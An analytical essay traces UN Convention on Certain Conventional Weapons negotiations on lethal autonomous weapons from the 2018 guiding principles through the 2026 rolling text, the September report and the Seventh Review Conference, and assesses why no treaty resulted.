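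To get past the arguments over the word "control", Gill showed delegates a diagram of the points at which people can influence a weapon. The "sunrise slide", as delegates called it, ran from political decisions before development, through design, testing, training and deployment, to use and the assessment afterwards. It let delegations discuss specific human tasks without first choosing between "control" and "judgment". But it suited the American position better than the Campaign's, because it included decisions made years before an attack as part of the human role. Some delegations said that spreading control over many stages need not dilute responsibility, which may be true but doesn't settle whether people would still control the attack itself.

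The 2018 report reflects this difference. In a summary for which he alone was responsible, Gill recorded that delegations "generally viewed human control as core concept" for moving the discussion forward. The conclusions, which everyone had to accept, call instead for human responsibility and accountability. They add that responsibility "could extend" to intervening in a weapon's operation, where feasible and if the law makes this necessary.

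The Group did not produce a working definition. It noted in its report that some delegations considered one essential and others did not, and that autonomy is a spectrum with no obvious technical threshold. One suggestion that Gill summarised would have limited the subject to unmanned systems "other than ammunition", presumably excluding missiles. It was therefore as unclear as it had been in 2016 whether existing weapons belonged in the discussion.

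The policy options were clearer. The report set out four: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further work on applying existing law, and no new legal measures. Austria, Brazil and Chile formally proposed a mandate to negotiate the binding instrument. Opponents of a treaty let the Group list it as an option, but there was no consensus to pursue it. The Group could recommend only another ten days of discussion in 2019, which the parties cut to seven.

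Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia chaired the Group's seven days of meetings in 2019, on 25–29 March and 20–21 August. He added an agenda item on the technology's possible challenges to the law of armed conflict. According to the United Nations (2019) summary of his session, the item came from the opening words of the previous year's principles. The August meeting ran until three in the morning. Reaching Critical Will blamed Russia and the US for the thin result, saying that both had objected to references to human control as a critical issue. Russia also opposed wording about developing "a normative and operational framework". A version of that wording survived in the new two-year mandate, according to UNODA, though "framework" could mean anything from a treaty to a set of good practices.

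### The eleven guiding principles

The most lasting product of these years was a list of guiding principles. The Group agreed ten in August 2018 and added one in 2019. In plain words, they are:

1. The law of armed conflict applies fully to all weapons, including autonomous ones.
2. People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.
3. The interaction between people and machines should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. (This is the principle added in 2019.)
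4. States must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using the weapons, including by keeping them within a responsible human chain of command.
5. States that study, develop or acquire a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use, in line with their existing obligations.
6. States that develop or acquire the weapons should consider physical security, hacking, the risk that terrorists obtain them and the risk that they spread.
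7. Risk assessment and measures to reduce risk should be part of design, development, testing and deployment.
8. States should consider how the technology could help them comply with the law.
9. Policymakers should not treat the machines as if they were human.
10. Measures under the Convention should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology.
11. The Convention is an appropriate framework for dealing with the subject.

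The principles are not legally binding. The Group affirmed the original ten as "possible" principles to guide its own work, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The parties endorsed all eleven at their annual meeting in November 2019, according to UNODA, and annexed them to the meeting's report. The endorsement gave the principles more political weight but did not make them a protocol, which would bind the states that joined it. Where a principle restates existing law, as the first does, that law binds states regardless of the list.

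The principles also do not require a person to control the selection of targets or an individual attack, which most delegations had said mattered most. They mention only a "chain of human command and control". A weapon that chose its targets hours after launch could satisfy all eleven, provided that its use was lawful and a commander answered for it. The eighth principle is also compatible with the American argument that autonomy can reduce civilian harm. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS issues draft report after second 2019 meeting* (2019) shows that the 2019 addition changed little. It requires the interaction between people and machines to produce lawful use, which states were already obliged to ensure.

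France and Germany nevertheless presented the list as a political declaration, through a diplomatic initiative called the Alliance for Multilateralism. Article 36 (2019) noted the relabelling and pointed out that only one paragraph was new since 2018. The new label made the result look stronger than it was, because the political declaration discussed in 2018 would have affirmed that human control over the use of force is necessary, and the principles do not.

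### A lost year or a shared understanding?

The Campaign called 2017 a "lost year" for diplomacy. It wanted a mandate to negotiate by the end of 2018 and a protocol banning the weapons by the end of 2019, but got neither. Human Rights Watch told the November 2017 session that the Convention "is failing" to treat the subject as urgent. Teicher, who was not speaking for the Campaign, thought the Group had "run in circles" around questions that had been open since 2014.

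Gill defended the record that December in an article for the UN's magazine, *UN Chronicle* (United Nations, 2018). He saw it as an advantage that all the countries with established or emerging abilities in AI, including China, India, Israel, Russia and the US, belonged to the Convention. He called the agreement that the law of armed conflict applies "an important early assurance", though he conceded that it did not settle whether new law was needed. He argued that governments could use the principles and the Group's other conclusions to build any of the policy options, including a binding one. The chair's summary had helped by recording disagreements that would otherwise have blocked the report. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2019), also welcomed "steady progress" in collective understanding.

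Gill was judging his own chairmanship, and the military powers had already taken part in the informal talks. But he could fairly claim that they had now agreed to a common text on substance, whereas the informal meetings had produced one only on procedure. The Group's text committed Russia and the US, on paper, to the view that people must answer for what these weapons do. They could accept this easily because it did not require them to give up any weapon or change how they used one.

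The Campaign's timetable was demanding, but the expert group on explosive remnants of war had kept to a similar one on an easier subject. By August 2019, the Group on autonomous weapons could not even agree to call human control a critical issue.

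## Why had the Group produced no treaty by the end of 2026?

The Group's two-year mandate of 2019 ran out at the Sixth Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021 and opened no negotiations. The Japan Times (2021) reported that Japan, the United States and other countries had blocked any move towards binding rules. The parties instead told the Group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts*, 2022). The measures could follow "the example of existing protocols" or "other options", wording that left room for a treaty or almost anything else.

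### Mandates without the word "negotiate"

Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil chaired the Group in 2022. The Group met informally for three of the five days of its March session and did not adopt an agenda until 25 July, when the second session opened. By then, eleven states, mostly Latin American, had submitted a draft sixth protocol, while the US and five allies had proposed a list of principles and good practices. The Group recorded both approaches as options but agreed on little of substance. It concluded that states are responsible for their wrongful acts and that people who plan and conduct attacks must obey the law of armed conflict, which hardly anyone had disputed, and it recommended intensifying its existing work.

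In November 2023, the parties changed the Group's task to "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in United Nations, 2025). The decision added "without prejudging its nature", so the instrument could be a treaty or a non-binding declaration. The Group would meet for ten days a year and report to the Seventh Review Conference in 2026, finishing before the end of 2025 if possible. Reaching Critical Will fairly warned that the caveats gave "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations", but the Group did at last have a text to write.

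The parties were also disputing procedure. At the 2023 meeting, Russia objected to observers, so the parties met informally throughout and negotiated the outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. A year later, Russia would not confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers, as Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*. The annual meeting of November 2025 skipped its general debate and lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

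### Prohibiting some weapons and restricting the rest

Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the Group from 2024 to 2026, introduced a "rolling text" in August 2024. It was a draft of possible elements, divided into boxes by subject, which he revised as delegations commented. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) opens with the caveat that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots pointed out that states had no obligation to adopt whatever version emerged.

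The December version characterises an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. This is close to the functional approach the ICRC proposed a decade earlier.

Armed forces would find it hard to accept a ban on everything covered by a definition this wide, so the draft had two tiers. States would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and restrict how they develop and use the others. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the first tier of the July 2026 draft prohibited using an autonomous weapon if its effects in an attack could not be anticipated and limited as the law of armed conflict requires. The second tier called for human judgement and control, with specific measures for exercising them, and for testing in realistic and varied conditions.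 It also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. A gun that defends a ship against missiles could be allowed under these rules. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty, who spoke for the organisation on 1 September, called the structure "a valuable framework".

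The ICRC considered the draft good enough to start negotiations but wanted two additions so that it would "not merely restate" existing law: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus can be a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but a machine might strike it after it has returned to carrying civilians. The second rule was still in the December 2025 text but was gone by July. Even before the final session, much of the prohibited tier therefore covered conduct that was already illegal.

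Support for negotiating still grew. Brazil told the September 2025 session on behalf of 42 states that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states agreed, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026), as the Campaign now calls itself, counted 66 of them as parties to the Convention.

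### The report of September 2026

The Group's last session under this mandate ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026 and ended with a consensus report. AFP described an agreement by "128 countries" in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). That figure is the number of parties to the Convention, none of which objected.

Three weeks later, the Washington Post described how the text had changed during the session, citing three people familiar with the talks and documents it had seen. According to a summary by the Ukrainian outlet NV, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), American and Russian diplomats worked on the draft behind closed doors for about fifteen hours. Each country brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice the size of other delegations. They removed the requirements that systems be "predictable" and "reliable", a clause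 on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people verify targets identified by AI before a strike. Neither government answered the Post's questions.

Delegations' statements at a preparatory meeting the following week fit this account. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript and so not an exact record, reports that Austria regretted that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The adopted text, as in den Bosch described it, requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. That is weaker on predictability than the July draft, because an operator can understand that a weapon is unreliable. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of guidance on applying human control in practice. Italy said people exercise human judgement and control "directly or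 indirectly", which would not require anyone to check each target.

The report still had substance after the deletions. France said it still contained clear prohibitions and reaffirmed human control, and the US praised its paragraphs on "control and human judgment". Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told the Post that the changes could let machines make life-and-death decisions "without human control". Her claim went a little further than the text, though indirect control might mean only that a human decides to launch the weapon. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch accepted the report as a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

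The Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus how the work should continue. It did not recommend negotiations.

### Five days in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. The fullest account is *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, so his judgements are partisan, but he gives the successive wordings in detail.

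Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Its objection concerned observers, including the European Union and civil-society groups, according to a Euronews report cited in EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), and the talks moved into an informal format. The UN's draft report does not name any government as responsible.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on a binding agreement. A proposal for a protocol by 2028 dominated the week. Løvold says a clear majority backed it. A dozen states supported a one-year deadline. At the mid-point, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. The EU wanted an "ambitious negotiating mandate" but left the legal form open. The US preferred continued work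 by consensus towards a non-binding instrument.

By Thursday evening, delegations had put all the operative parts of the proposal in square brackets, which usually mark disagreement. They had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate" and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". The new text would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add rules only "where necessary". On Friday afternoon the term "framework protocol" appeared. Nobody seemed able to explain it, since the Convention is already a framework for protocols.

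Supporters of a treaty then made concessions through the night. The framework protocol became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then that instrument without the presumption. At about two in the morning, the draft would have had the parties "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and delegates said its ambassador had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, both terms had been removed. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left its legal status open.

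The Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" and described it as a mandate to begin drafting. Ziegler (2026) reproduces the ministry's release in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, beside a much less enthusiastic report from the broadcaster Swissinfo. Switzerland had chaired the conference and had reason to present it as a success, but the ministry has a point. The parties had also used the verb "elaborate" in 2021, but applied it to "possible measures", whereas an instrument is at least a document that states might adopt. The instrument could be a political declaration, however, and any party can prevent it from becoming a protocol. The draft conference report provides for the Group's costs in 2027 and puts the subject on the provisional agenda of a meeting in 2028.

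### Why it took so long

Campaigners mainly blame the consensus rule. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said it had led to "an empty agreement" that ignored the majority, and on the last night a very small number of states overruled nearly a hundred. Russia also used the rule to disrupt meetings before they reached substantive issues. Before the conference, In den Bosch had replied to such criticism that the September report was produced under the same rule and showed the Convention's continuing value. The parties had also adopted all their protocols by consensus. The rule does not by itself prevent agreement, but any agreement must be acceptable to the most reluctant state.

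The weak mandates seem to be more an effect of opposition to a treaty than a cause of the Group's failure to produce one. Each mandate avoided the word "negotiate" because states that opposed a treaty had to approve it. The earlier groups on explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions also suggest that the parties' willingness to agree mattered more than the mandate.

The lack of a definition can't have been the main obstacle to a treaty, at least for Russia, although governments had for years given it as a reason to wait. In September 2026 the Group agreed on a characterisation, which the American delegate said had "long eluded us", and eleven weeks later Russia still refused to negotiate. Arguments over definition did use up time. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) describes how they took up part of the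 week-long session in September 2025.

The US said the Group had too little time. It had met formally for thirty days in three years, and the American delegate said it had needed longer to settle how existing law applies and when states should review modified systems. The US asked for more sessions each year and for specialist subgroups. Panama said five days a year would be plenty if the Group had no mandate to negotiate, because it would then repeat ten years of discussion. More time would have helped states that wanted an agreement and were stuck on the details, but it would probably not have changed Russia's view of the word "negotiate".

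The interests of the military powers explain more. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions. It said the weapons could reduce harm, and that states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. In November its foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called restrictions or bans "premature", the word Russia had used in 2016. The US wanted to clarify how existing law applies and have states share their practices voluntarily. A Reuters report from March 2026, carried by ThePrint, lists both countries among those that thought existing law sufficient. Supporters of new rules responded by repeating a long-standing concern about gaps in accountability.

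The wish of Russia and the US to keep their freedom of action explains their refusal better than their view that existing law is enough. A government can hold that view sincerely, but it would then have given up little by accepting a protocol that mostly codified existing law, which was roughly what was on offer by Thursday night. The Post reported that US forces had used a chatbot to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran. A rule that people must verify such targets before a strike would have affected operations already under way. Lex International also named India and Israel as key opponents of negotiations. The consensus rule let these states block a treaty in Geneva, whereas in a forum that votes they could only have stayed out of one.

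### Staying in the Convention or leaving it

The UN General Assembly is such a forum, and states that wanted faster progress had been using it since 2023. That December the Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/62 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and called consultations in New York. In den Bosch's statement *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* records that he briefed those consultations on the Group's work. In November 2025, 156 states supported a further resolution in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The US had voted for the first two resolutions but voted against this one.

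According to the United Nations record, one delegation objected in 2023 that the Assembly was undermining the Group, which it called "the only and best forum" for the subject. The delegation cited the eleven guiding principles in support, but they call the Convention "an appropriate framework" rather than the only one.

There is a better argument for keeping the talks within the Convention. Japan and South Korea stressed that its members include the major military powers, whose weapons any rules would most need to cover. India and South Africa feared that parallel talks would produce competing rules. South Africa's view is especially credible because it wanted a negotiating mandate and so had nothing to gain from delay. Panama suggested a middle course under Article 8, which allows a majority of parties to call a conference on a new protocol, although adopting the protocol would probably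 still require consensus.

Løvold concluded after the conference that states serious about a treaty would now have to pursue one "elsewhere". Outside the Convention, a majority could write clear prohibitions and extend them to policing. Russia and the US would probably stay out, as they did with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. That drawback looks smaller after November 2026, because working within the Convention had not persuaded either country to accept binding rules.

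The Assembly votes probably overstate how many states would join a separate negotiation, because voting for a resolution that calls for consultations commits a government to very little. Nine months after 166 states voted for such a resolution, only 42 joined Brazil's statement that they were ready to negotiate on the rolling text. That number was much higher by the Review Conference, but some states that favoured a treaty, including South Africa, wanted to negotiate it in the Convention.
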